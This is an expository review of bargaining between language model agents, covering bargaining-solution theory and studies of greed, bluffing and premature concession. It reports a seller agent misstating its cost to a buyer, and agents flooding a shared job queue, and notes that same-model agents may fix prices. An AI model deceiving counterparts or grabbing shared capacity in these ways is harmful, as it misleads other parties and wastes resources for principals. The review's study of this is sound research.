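# Mediators and Engineered Focal Points in Bargaining Between Language Model Agents

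## What counts as a good deal between two agents?

A language model agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that someone has instructed to pursue a goal and equipped to send messages, make offers and accept them. Such agents now bargain with one another over prices, goods, bandwidth and computing capacity, usually for a principal, the person or organisation whose interests they are supposed to look after. In December 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell for about seventy employees for a week. The employees explained what they wanted and what prices they hoped for, then left the agents to bargain. The agents closed 186 deals involving more than 4,000 dollars, according to *Who Should Know What?* by Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026).

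Agents do not always reach good deals on their own, and researchers have borrowed two aids from human bargaining. An engineered focal point is a division that a designer makes stand out, so that each party expects the other to expect it. A mediator is a third party that suggests deals to the parties or makes choices for them. Whether either aid helps depends on what counts as a good deal, and bargaining theory has several definitions, which often lead to different deals.

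### How a bargaining experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from artificial games, in which the experimenter chooses what the item is worth to each side and writes these values into the agents' prompts, the text instructions each model receives before it acts. The experimenter can then measure exactly how well the agents did, which isn't possible in a real sale because nobody knows these values for certain.

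Erdogan and colleagues have two agents negotiate the sale of a single item. The seller's prompt gives the seller's cost of parting with the item, and the buyer's prompt gives the item's value to the buyer. Both prompts explain that the seller earns the price minus the cost, the buyer earns the value minus the price, and each earns zero if they fail to agree. The prompts tell each agent to maximise its own payoff, with no bonus for agreement, equality or fairness, so an agent that makes concessions just to be nice is departing from its instructions.

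The agents then take turns. When an agent mentions a price in conversation, it is often unclear whether that price is a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, solve this by separating formal offers from messages. Their agents use structured commands, which a simulator carries out, to make an offer, accept or reject one, send a free-text message, look up past prices or walk away. An agent can flatter, plead or bluff in its messages, but only a formal offer binds it. Talks last at most ten rounds.

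Erdogan and colleagues also run a trading game without money, in which agents A and B swap units of different goods. A speaks first, and in the main version the agents can send at most eight messages in total. A counteroffer replaces the previous offer, and acceptance carries out the trade at once. The agent sending the last message may answer an offer but may not make a new one, because the other agent would have no turn left to reply. If the messages run out without a trade, both agents keep the goods they started with.

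Experimenters also decide what each agent learns about the other. The trading game has three levels of information. An agent knows only its own values at the lowest level, also learns which good the other agent prefers at the middle level, and gets the other agent's exact values at the highest. Bergemann and colleagues keep the two sides' limits hidden throughout, so neither agent can tell at the start whether a worthwhile deal exists. No such deal exists in roughly 35% of the scenarios they generate, and the right result in those scenarios is no deal.

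When the talks end, a program uses the true values to calculate what each agent got, but it is less obvious what the program should do with those numbers.

### Gains, limits and waste

The disagreement outcome is what each party gets if there is no deal. In the sale it is zero for both, and in the trading game it is the goods each agent already holds. A party's gain is the value it gets from a deal minus the value of its disagreement outcome, so it should refuse any deal that gives it a negative gain.

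The reservation price is the worst price a party would still accept, as distinct from the price it hopes for. A buyer who would like to pay 500 dollars but would go to 1,000 if necessary has a reservation price of 1,000 dollars. The buyer's agent needs to know this number, and the seller's agent would benefit from knowing it.

Suppose the seller's reservation price is 40 and the buyer's is 100. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off, or at least no worse off. At 70 each side gains 30. At 90 the seller gains 50 and the buyer 10. The total gain is 60 whatever the price, so the price only determines how they split it. If the seller's reservation price were 100 and the buyer's 40, no price would suit both.

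A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change to it would help one party without hurting another. An inefficient deal is wasteful, because one party could have had more without the other getting less. But efficiency is a weak test, and choosing among efficient deals requires another criterion. In the sale above, every price from 40 to 100 is efficient, including 99, which gives the seller 59 of the 60 available.

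### Three ways to rank deals

The modern treatment of that choice starts with *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which the mathematician John Nash described a bargaining situation as a set of points. Each point represents an agreement open to the two parties, and its coordinates are their gains. The point where both gains are zero represents no cooperation. A solution is a rule that selects one point from any such set.

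Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gains of A and B. Three rules matter most for mediators, because each gives a mediator a single quantity to maximise:

$$\text{total gains} = g_A + g_B$$

$$\text{Nash product} = g_A \times g_B$$

$$\text{smallest gain} = \min(g_A, g_B)$$

The utilitarian rule maximises total gains. It counts a unit of gain the same whoever receives it, so it favours efficiency regardless of how the parties share the gains. The egalitarian rule maximises the gain of whichever party gains least.

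The Nash product falls between them. It is zero if either party gains nothing, and for a given total it is highest when the two gains are equal. A small change to the deal raises the product if it increases one party's gain by a larger percentage than it cuts the other's. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) computes the deal with the highest sum and the deal with the highest product as separate yardsticks, and notes that the product encourages fairness and keeps any player from ending up with nothing.

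All three belong to one mathematical family, as *Budget-feasible Maximum Nash Social Welfare Allocation is Almost Envy-free* (2020) sets out. For $n$ parties with gains $g_1, \dots, g_n$, define

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, which ranks deals as total gains do. As $p$ falls towards zero, it approaches the $n$-th root of the product, which ranks deals as the Nash product does. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, only the smallest gain counts. Lowering $p$ therefore gives more weight to the worse-off party, and there are infinitely many possible values besides these three named cases.

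### One trade, three answers

In the one-item sale, the three rules hardly conflict. Total gains are the same at every price, and the Nash product and the smallest gain are both highest at the midpoint, 70. The rules start to conflict when the parties care about several things to different degrees.

This example uses values from Erdogan and colleagues. Agent A holds four units of good X and one of good Y, and values them at 10 and 90 per unit. Agent B holds one unit of X and four of Y, and values them at 60 and 40 per unit. Each agent places a higher value on the good the other has more of, so they should trade. If A gives B all four units of X for $t$ units of Y, A gains $90t - 40$ and B gains $240 - 40t$.

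| Units of Y that A receives | A's gain | B's gain | Smallest gain | Nash product | Total gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 250 |
| 2 | 140 | 160 | 140 | 22,400 | 300 |
| 3 | 230 | 120 | 120 | 27,600 | 350 |
| 4 | 320 | 80 | 80 | 25,600 | 400 |

The smaller of the two gains is highest at $t = 2$, the Nash product at $t = 3$ and total gains at $t = 4$. This remains true when every other possible whole-unit trade between the two agents is included. All four deals in the table are Pareto-efficient, so efficiency does not single one out. By contrast, swapping two X for two Y gives gains of 160 and 40, which is inefficient because both agents do better at $t = 3$. An instruction to find an "efficient and fair" deal therefore does not identify a single deal here.

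Each unit of Y that moves from B to A lowers B's gain by 40 and raises A's by 90. Total gains rise by 50 each time, so the utilitarian rule moves all of the Y to A. The Nash product peaks one unit earlier, because moving from three units to four raises A's gain by 39% but cuts B's by a third.

The deal at $t = 4$ swaps four units for four, so it is also the one that looks most even from outside. B gets only 80 of the 400 in total gains because A values Y far more than B values X, making each one-for-one exchange worth 80 to A and 20 to B. An observer who could see the goods but not the values could not tell that the gains were unequal.

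These criteria would no longer conflict if the agents could use money. If the values were in dollars and A could pay cash, the agents could make the four-for-four swap and A could pay B 120, leaving each with a gain of 200. That deal has the highest total gain, the highest product of gains and the highest minimum gain. Nash made the same point about barter: once the parties share a medium of exchange, they should pick the swap with the largest total gain and use money to equalise the profit. Agents that can trade only goods, bandwidth or time slots still have to choose which criterion to follow.

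Nash's own barter example shows the same tension. Bill and Jack have nine objects between them, and the product of their gains is highest when Bill gives Jack a book, whip, ball and bat for a pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5. But the ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product from 60 to 56.

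### Why the product, and why not

Nash justified the product by listing conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and showing that only the product meets them. The first is efficiency, which requires that no other available deal be better for both parties. The second is symmetry, which requires that the parties gain equally if their situations are interchangeable. The third, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that removing other deals from the list not change which deal is chosen. All three assume that a party's utilities represent its preferences, including preferences over gambles, and that multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves those preferences unchanged.

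The proof starts by rescaling the two parties' numbers so that the deal with the highest product becomes the point (1, 1). No available point can then have gains that sum to more than 2. Nash lets the parties settle by lottery, and if such a point existed, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the available points therefore fit inside a larger region that is symmetric between the parties and ends at the line where gains sum to 2. In that region, (1, 1) is the only point that satisfies efficiency and symmetry. It remains available when the region is shrunk back to the real set, so by the third condition it is still the solution. In the trade above, allowing lotteries moves Nash's answer slightly, to three units of Y for certain plus a two-in-nine chance of a fourth.

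Two of the three rules depend on the assumption about scale. Tripling all of B's values in the trade, to 180 for X and 120 for Y, leaves B's preferences unchanged. The Nash product is still highest at $t = 3$, but the other two rules swap choices. Among the four deals in the table, the smallest gain is now highest at $t = 4$ and the total gain at $t = 1$. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) traces this to two views of what utility numbers mean. In Nash's solution they represent only one person's preferences, while the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions need them to measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Erdogan and colleagues fix the scale by making each agent's two values in the two-good game add up to 100. Outside the laboratory, anyone building a mediator to maximise the total or the smallest gain must first decide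 how much of A's gain is worth a given amount of B's.

Disagreement outcomes matter too. Suppose B has another trading partner who would give it a gain of 100. Every figure in B's column drops by 100, and the Nash product is now highest at $t = 2$, a better deal for B than before, even though the goods and what each party wants are unchanged. Keith Hankins and Peter Vanderschraaf, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, call this a threat advantage, because the party that loses less from a breakdown can press for more. The utilitarian rule ignores this advantage. Total gains are still highest at $t = 4$, where B would end up 20 worse off than with its other partner and should refuse. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives this as the reason theorists do not usually count maximising the sum as a bargaining solution.

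The product also has defects. For example, if new deals become available that all favour one party, that party can end up with less than before. The egalitarian rule avoids this but depends on scale. Hankins and Vanderschraaf conclude that no solution meets every condition one might reasonably want, and that none is clearly best.

Nash also assumed that the parties are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. The last assumption doesn't hold for agents that are deliberately given private values, which limits how well they can be expected to do. Bergemann and colleagues cite Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that, when a buyer and seller each know only their own value, no trading rule without an outside subsidy can generally secure every worthwhile trade while keeping both sides honest and willing to take part. Even competent agents may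 therefore miss some worthwhile deals.

An experimenter who scores the results has to pick a rule anyway. Erdogan and colleagues score the trading game by total gains, as a share of the highest total possible, and the one-item sale by the Nash product, scaled so that an equal split scores one and no deal scores zero. These choices are sensible, but they affect what counts as success. Under the total-gains rule, two agents that settled on $t = 2$ in the table, the most equal deal they could reach, would score 75%, while the four-for-four swap, which gives B a fifth of the gains, would score 100%.

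## Do language model agents take too much?

In the sale with limits of 40 and 100, a seller can ask for too much in two ways. If it gets a price of 99, the buyer keeps only 1 of the 60 available. Such an unequal division hurts the other side's principal, but the agent's own principal may be very happy with it. If the seller holds out for 105, there is no deal and both sides get nothing. Reducing the total in this way can leave both principals worse off.

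When agents trade several goods, a single demand can do both kinds of harm and still end in a deal.

### Extractive counteroffers

In the earlier trade, A holds four units of X and B holds four of Y, and the four-for-four swap gives A a gain of 320 and B a gain of 80. Suppose A proposes this swap, and B asks for all four X but offers only three Y. B's gain rises by 40, to 120, while A's falls by 90, to 230, so the total drops from 400 to 350. Erdogan and colleagues call this an extractive counteroffer, meaning one that raises the gain of the agent making it but lowers total gains, compared with the offer it replaces. A is still far better off than with no trade, so it may well accept.

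B could push further, down to one Y for four X, which would give B 200 and A 50. A has much less room. By holding back one X, it can get at most 330 without leaving B worse off than before, and B would then gain only 20. Before running any models, Erdogan and colleagues calculated this room for 90 such markets and sorted them into equal groups of 30, where A has more room, B has more, or both have the same.

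They then tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, with each model bargaining against a copy of itself. Each pair played every market at all three levels of disclosure.

In these two-good markets, the total is always highest when each agent hands over all of its plentiful good, and an agent that knows which good the other prefers can already tell that equal swaps help both sides. With exact values, it can also tell how little the other agent would settle for. GPT-6 Sol agents obtained 97.7% of the available gains at the middle level, without exact values, but only 90.8% with them. In the markets where B had more room, their extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total and A's fell by 22.5%, so A lost about two units for every one that B won. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 shifted in the same direction, and GPT-5.1's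 share of the available gains fell from 97.2% to 88.4%.

With exact values, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 72.1% to 85.6% and GPT-6 Luna from 68.9% to 79.0%. Both had been missing good trades, and the extra detail helped them propose better ones. Exact values also led Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 to raise both agents' gains in all three groups of markets. GPT-6 Luna made more extractive counteroffers in every group, but its total still rose. The number of such counteroffers is therefore a poor measure of harm. They do damage when the other agent accepts one instead of a better offer that was already available.

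Exact values also become more useful as trades get more complex. With ten goods, handing over everything plentiful yields only 43% to 72% of the maximum total, so agents have to work out which goods to include. In these markets, exact values raised the total for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol almost unchanged. GPT-5.1, whose total had fallen in the two-good markets, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

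### The advantage of going first

In the sale of a single item, a demand can only change the split or prevent the deal. Erdogan and colleagues used 15 pairs of costs and values, let the seller go first in half the negotiations, and allowed two, four or six messages. The middle level of disclosure here meant telling the agents that a profitable price existed, but not what it was.

With two messages, one agent names a price and the other accepts or rejects it, which economists call an ultimatum game. In theory, a responder that cares only about its own payoff should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should keep nearly everything. GPT-5.1 sellers who went first got 68.8% of the gains at the middle level and 97.3% when both sides' limits were known. When the buyer went first, the seller's share fell from 27.4% to 0.4% between the same two levels. The division with known limits is about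 as unequal as it can be, but neither agent has made a mistake, given its instructions.

Longer talks usually weakened the advantage of going first, because the second agent could answer with its own price. With six messages and full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5% when they went first and 32.6% when they went second. Grok 4.7 was an exception, as its sellers still got 98.7% when they went first and 17.4% when they went second.

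Grok 4.7 also shows that the two harms can move in opposite directions. With six messages, going from the middle level to full disclosure raised its agreement rate from 80% to 100%, so no deals were lost. But the average Nash score of its agreements, where an equal split scores one, fell from 0.89 to 0.17. A split of about 95.5 to 4.5 would score 0.17. The agents proposed balanced prices during the negotiations but settled on other ones.

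Some agents demanded more as time ran out. In six-message talks, the fifth message is the last chance to make an offer, so an offer made then is an ultimatum. With full disclosure, 17 of GPT-5.1's 30 negotiations against itself reached such an offer, and in 13 of them the agent demanded more than in its previous offer. At the middle disclosure level, five negotiations reached one, and the demand rose in two. Disclosure also affects which negotiations are still open by the fifth message, so the two levels aren't cleanly comparable.

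An agent can also lose a good deal by bluffing. In one negotiation, a Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of 26.6, and neither knew the other's number. The buyer offered 25. The seller correctly calculated in its private notes that this would earn it 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. It then turned down a final offer of 26, and both sides got nothing. This is a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often such bluffs backfire.

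### Auctions where the prices fail to meet

The largest losses came in a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Three buyers each want one unit of a good, and three sellers each have one. All six submit a single price at the same time, without communicating. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, and the auction stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price.

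Suppose a buyer values the good at 80 and a seller's cost is 40. If the buyer bids 55 in the hope of a bargain and the seller asks 65 for the same reason, they don't trade, and a gain of 40 disappears. Erdogan and colleagues compared agents that knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost with agents that knew all the numbers. The figures are shares of the maximum gain:

| Model | Rankings only | All values and costs |
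|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Total gains fell for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The study's confidence intervals account for differences between markets but not for variation in a model's answers to the same prompt, so a change as small as Sonnet 5's deserves little weight. The drops for Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are larger and deserve more.

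The agents' prices matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, each model would have obtained more than 99% of the available gains. The losses came from the gap between bids and asking prices. When agents were given the exact numbers, sellers asked for more above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Nine models completed fewer trades in the markets where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a wide margin, and missing those trades lost the largest gains.

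Greedy pricing is riskier in the auction than in a sale. A buyer in a sale sees the seller's price before answering, and can accept a bad split if the alternative is nothing. In the auction, both sides commit to a price without seeing the other's, so the trade can fail even when both prices are only moderately ambitious.

### Agreements that fall short

Agents can also waste gains without demanding too much. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 buying and selling tasks covering online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals. The agents negotiate price and other terms, such as delivery date or lease length. Each agent has hidden weights for these terms and is instructed to keep them confidential.

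The price only moves money from one side to the other, but the other terms can change the total value of the deal. If a landlord would pay 50 dollars for each extra month on a lease, and the tenant would accept each one for 10 dollars, lengthening the lease by a month creates 40 dollars of value, which the two sides can split by adjusting the rent. The agents can agree on any contract both can tolerate, but to find that gain they have to learn what the other side cares about.

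Liu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ran out of time in only 0.6% to 8.2% of tasks, but their agreements produced, on average, only 57% to 67% of the maximum total gains. No more than 8.9% of any model's agreements were both nearly efficient and reasonably even. For a fully efficient deal, "reasonably even" means that neither side gets more than about 72% of the gains.

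Nearly efficient deals were also often uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached nearly efficient deals most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% of its agreements passed the tests for both efficiency and evenness. For GPT-5.4, 14.5% of agreements were nearly efficient and 8.1% passed both tests. Talks lasted between 3.2 and 6.6 rounds on average, although the rules allowed 20. The agents therefore seem more likely to have settled for the first tolerable contract than to have held out for too much, so a low total does not prove greed.

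### Demands in a market with rivals

A seller who gets a customer to accept a high price can still lose the business to a cheaper competitor. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) tested this in a simulated freight market. Nine negotiating programs, none of them language models, represented shippers with goods to move and carriers with trucks. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at once, for up to twelve turns. A matching procedure then decided which agreed deals went ahead, with shippers preferring the cheapest carriers.

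One carrier program had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with a reward for closing at a good price in one-to-one talks without rival carriers. It won a shipment in 62% of negotiations when the market was balanced, but in only 16% when shippers were scarce. Its average earnings fell from $90 to $41 per negotiation.

Even so, it came fifth of the nine carriers in that market on earnings, making about 255 dollars on each shipment it won. A program trained against rivals won 92% of the time but made about 40 dollars per shipment, and it earned slightly less overall. Whether the first program took too much depends on its principal. A carrier might be content with the program if it can afford idle trucks, but not if it has to keep them moving.

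De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also entered nine older language models with openly available weights, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. These models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none, but rarely because they demanded too much. As carriers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave too much away, winning a shipment every time but at prices averaging $113 and $136 below the route's reference price. The largest DeepSeek model almost never completed a deal because it kept running past a 90-second limit on the researchers' single graphics card. These results are weak evidence about the models that companies would use today.

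### Crowding without bargaining

Agents can also take too much when they aren't bargaining. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a computer system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

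The agents in this experiment competed for capacity but didn't bargain, since none made an offer that another could refuse and there was no deal to divide. The experiment shows what can happen when agents have no procedure for sharing capacity, but it doesn't show that they bargain greedily. Anthropic attributes much of the problem to similarity, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. This can also help them fix prices. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of a project the same name. If one agent responds to a full queue by asking more often, the others probably will too. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but warns that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how readily the model collaborates.

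Earlier models had similar trouble with shared resources. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, which simulates a shared fishery, a shared pasture and a pollution problem. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), five copies of a model privately choose how much to take each month, and the resource is lost for good if it falls below five units. All but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%.

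Those agents may have taken too much because of bad arithmetic as much as greed. Groups did better when a prompt told them how much they could take before the stock would shrink, framed as a thought about what would happen if everyone took more. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) found that most of the improvement came from the number and little from the moral principle.

### Why agents demand so much

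The simplest explanation is that the agents were following their instructions. In their trading prompt, Erdogan and colleagues tell each agent to maximise its own gain, not to accept an offer merely because it brings some gain, and to prefer a better counteroffer that the other side would probably accept. Following these instructions naturally leads to extractive counteroffers. The study did not test the two negotiators with a milder goal, so it can't show how much of their behaviour comes from the prompt.

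An older experiment, *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024), did vary the goal. Six GPT-4 agents negotiated a building project with five open issues and 720 possible deals. A deal passed if it met the minimum demands of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and a party with a veto. When the prompts told every agent to compromise, 81% of games ended in a valid deal. This fell to 57% when one party that wanted limits on the project had instructions to maximise its own score, and to 27% when the proposer, who also made the final offer, had those instructions instead. Some of the deals that passed gave the score-maximising agent too much at the others' expense.

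So changing GPT-4's instructions was enough to cause both harms. GPT-3.5 was given the same incentives but failed to make proposals that matched them, which suggests that a model needs some skill to be greedy effectively. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated the experiments on more models and examined whether the game supports objective comparisons between them. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues summarise the result as showing that ranking models this way is less objective than it first appears. This is a reason to distrust rankings based on the game, but it matters less when comparing one model under two sets of instructions.

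Instructions can't explain why the same model behaves differently when it learns more. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, the goal stayed fixed and only the disclosed information changed, so the falls for GPT-6 Sol in trade and for Opus 5.5 in auctions must come from how the agents used the information. A further test on four models points the same way. The sellers' share of the gains fell when only the buyers in an auction knew the exact values and costs, and rose when only the sellers knew them. Disclosing the numbers does damage when agents use them to work out how much they can extract. A mediator that received the numbers and aimed for the highest total instead proposed trades close to the best possible.

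An agent also gains more from information it can use. Compared with the middle level of disclosure, telling only the seller the buyer's limit in two-message sales raised the seller's gain for all ten models when the seller went first. When the buyer went first, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten.

The remaining explanation is a difference between the models. With the same prompts and information, GPT-6 Sol did worse and Sonnet 5 did better. Some of this may be a ceiling effect. When a model already obtains 97.7% of the gains, extra detail can hardly raise the total and can easily lower it, while a model at 72.1% has plenty of room to improve. But starting level doesn't explain everything, because in auctions Sonnet 5's result barely changed while Opus 5.5, which began at almost the same level, lost 30 points.

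Some of these patterns held when Erdogan and colleagues paired different models. Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 together gained between 10.8 and 23.8 percentage points from exact values in trade, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points in the markets where one side had more room to extract. Other patterns did not hold, such as the benefit of full disclosure in auctions where Gemini 3.7 Flash faced only copies of itself. Full disclosure worsened results in every mixed auction that included it.

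A model's record against its own copies is therefore an unreliable guide to how it will bargain with a different model. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues address this problem for agents dividing a set of items that they value differently. They treat the choice of model as a move in a larger game and estimate which mixes of models would be stable if each principal could choose which model to send. They then judge the models within those stable mixes by how much an agent loses by not switching to a better choice, by total welfare, and by whether either side would rather have the other's items. A model that does well only by exploiting pliant opponents looks less impressive if few principals would keep choosing those opponents.

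Capability also seems to matter, and it affects the two harms differently. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* compared more than 30 models in over 5,000 games of dividing items, bargaining over treaties and setting shared budgets. More capable models raised the total gains but also extracted more from weaker opponents, and the shift from fair to exploitative play fell within the range of current leading models. Treaty bargaining was more robust to gaps in ability than the other two games.

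## Do language model agents concede too early?

In the sale with limits of 40 and 100, a seller that accepts 50 makes a profit. But if the buyer would have paid 75 after another round or two, the seller's principal has missed out on 25 and will probably never know. This is premature concession, which means giving up gains that further bargaining would probably have secured. It is harder to spot than an excessive demand because it usually ends in a deal that both sides seem happy with.

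### When is a compromise too early?

Most concessions are sensible. Suppose the buyer offers 65, a gain of 25 for the seller, and the seller thinks it could get 80 by holding out, a gain of 40. If the chance that the buyer leaves is $q$, holding out gains the seller $40(1-q)$ on average, which is more than 25 when $q$ is below 37.5%. The seller would therefore concede too early by accepting 65 from a patient buyer, but not from one who has another seller waiting.

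Whether an agent concedes too early also depends on what its principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the office marketplace described earlier, one employee wanted the agent to come across as nice, not as a haggler, because the other traders were colleagues. That employee's agent could give up a few dollars and still be doing its job.

Researchers can rarely calculate $q$, so they look for indirect signs. The simplest is the share of the gains that an agent keeps. The seller that accepts 65 keeps 25 of the 60 available, or 42%. But a low share may only mean that the opponent was tough.

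A second sign is how far and how fast an agent's offers move, but this can also mislead. In one negotiation from a benchmark discussed below, a Claude Opus 4.6 seller went from 88 to 83 to 79 and kept 89% of the gains. In another, a Gemma 4 seller dropped from 75 to 68 in one step and still kept 84%, because the buyer would have paid at most 72.7.

The most direct evidence that an agent conceded too early is a better offer it could have had. Researchers can look for such an offer later in the same game, or they can have several agents bargain with identical opponents and see whether some get more.

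### Generous offers in a chip game

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, looked for missed offers in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, so it works like money. Each player has private values for the other colours, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. Players take turns proposing to swap one colour for another, and each gets three turns. If both of the other players accept a proposal, the computer picks one of them at random.

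The team, led from Google DeepMind, had 216 people play for real money. It then ran the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian program. The program begins with every possible set of values for the other players and rules out those that don't fit the trades they accept and reject. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. No game mixed people with agents or one type of agent with another.

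Qian and colleagues calculated the highest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off than at the start. With three colours, GPT-4o groups reached 62% of this maximum and human groups 59%. The Bayesian programs reached 74% to 80%, depending on the number of colours, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 42% to 45%.

GPT-4o and the humans got similar totals but traded very differently. People tended to offer about one chip for each chip they wanted. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, up to five for each one, and many of their proposals would have earned them little or lost them money. Other models readily accepted these proposals. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they gave, and their offers were often rejected. Qian and colleagues describe the models' offers as acceptance-seeking, meaning that the agent seems to aim more for acceptance than for profit.

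This hurts agents later in the game. In one example, a player who valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10 accepted nine blue for nine red and gained $1.80. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue for ten red, which would have gained the player $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues call this forced regret, because an earlier commitment rules out a better trade, and they found a lot of it among GPT-4o agents.

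Forced regret is a judgement in hindsight. The player in the example could not have known that a better offer was coming, and $1.80 was a good trade. The Bayesian programs did best even though they also accepted every offer that gave them a gain, so ready acceptance can't be the whole problem. The difference in what the models proposed is more telling.

The group totals also don't reflect much of what individual agents lose by overpaying. When GPT-4o overpays another copy of GPT-4o, the copy gains what the first one loses, so the group's total may not change. A principal whose agent faced a tougher opponent would notice the loss, but the study never mixed the groups, so it doesn't show how large that loss would be. Both models date from 2024.

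### Thirteen models, one opponent

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* with TERMS-Bench, in which every model bargains over a price with the same simulated opponent. A program decides the opponent's offers from its hidden limit, urgency and temperament. A language model puts those decisions into words but can't change them. Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations, and a worthwhile deal existed in 1,200 of them. If one model gains much more than another against this opponent, the second model could have gained more than it did.

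| Model | Deals reached when possible | Share of gains kept in those deals |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% |

Doubao, made by ByteDance, reached a deal almost every time and kept about 18 percentage points less than Opus 4.6. Its talks were also much shorter, averaging 2.1 rounds when it was selling and made the first offer, compared with 4.4 for Opus 4.6 and 5.0 for GLM-5.1. Together, these results are good evidence that Doubao conceded too early, since the same opponent gave more to the models that kept talking. GPT-4o-mini has a different problem, because it tends to start with a high demand, refuse to move and leave without a deal.

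Zhang and colleagues sort the models into bargaining styles and call GPT-5.4 an "accepter". GPT-5.4 closed about 32% of its deals by accepting the opponent's price, compared with 22% for Opus 4.6. However, the negotiation they use to illustrate this style is a poor example. GPT-5.4 is the seller and can accept as little as 17.8, while the buyer can pay at most 29.7. The seller comes down from 55 to 34.9 over several friendly rounds, then accepts 29.72. Zhang and colleagues score this as a gain of roughly zero, but a seller that gets the buyer's highest price has captured nearly all the surplus. The averages are better evidence that GPT-5.4 concedes too easily.

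Even those need careful interpretation, because a share of 53.5% is close to an equal split, which many people would call fair. It is a failure only for a principal who wanted as much as possible. A mediator trying to divide the gains evenly would find GPT-5.4 one of the easier agents to work with.

A bargainer that holds firm on its own offers can still concede too early. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple program that moved only 1% of the way towards its limit with each new offer. It kept 29.6% of the gains, less than a similar program that moved 30% each time. Almost all of the 1% program's deals ended with it accepting the opponent's price.

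Small differences in price add up. In 192 simulated purchases with realistic business costs, Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and missed 29% of the available profit. The best simple program earned $48,776 and missed half.

Agents sometimes fail to hold out for a better deal even when they have a scarce good, which should make holding out easier. In *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026), models play an economic board game in which they trade resources, run factories and bid for assets. In one game, an agent held a scarce technology token that several others wanted. It accepted the first offer as reasonable, without asking for more or letting the buyers compete. Feng and colleagues describe the agents in general as polite and passive, but they base this on reading game logs and don't report how often agents behaved this way.

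### Giving away more than half

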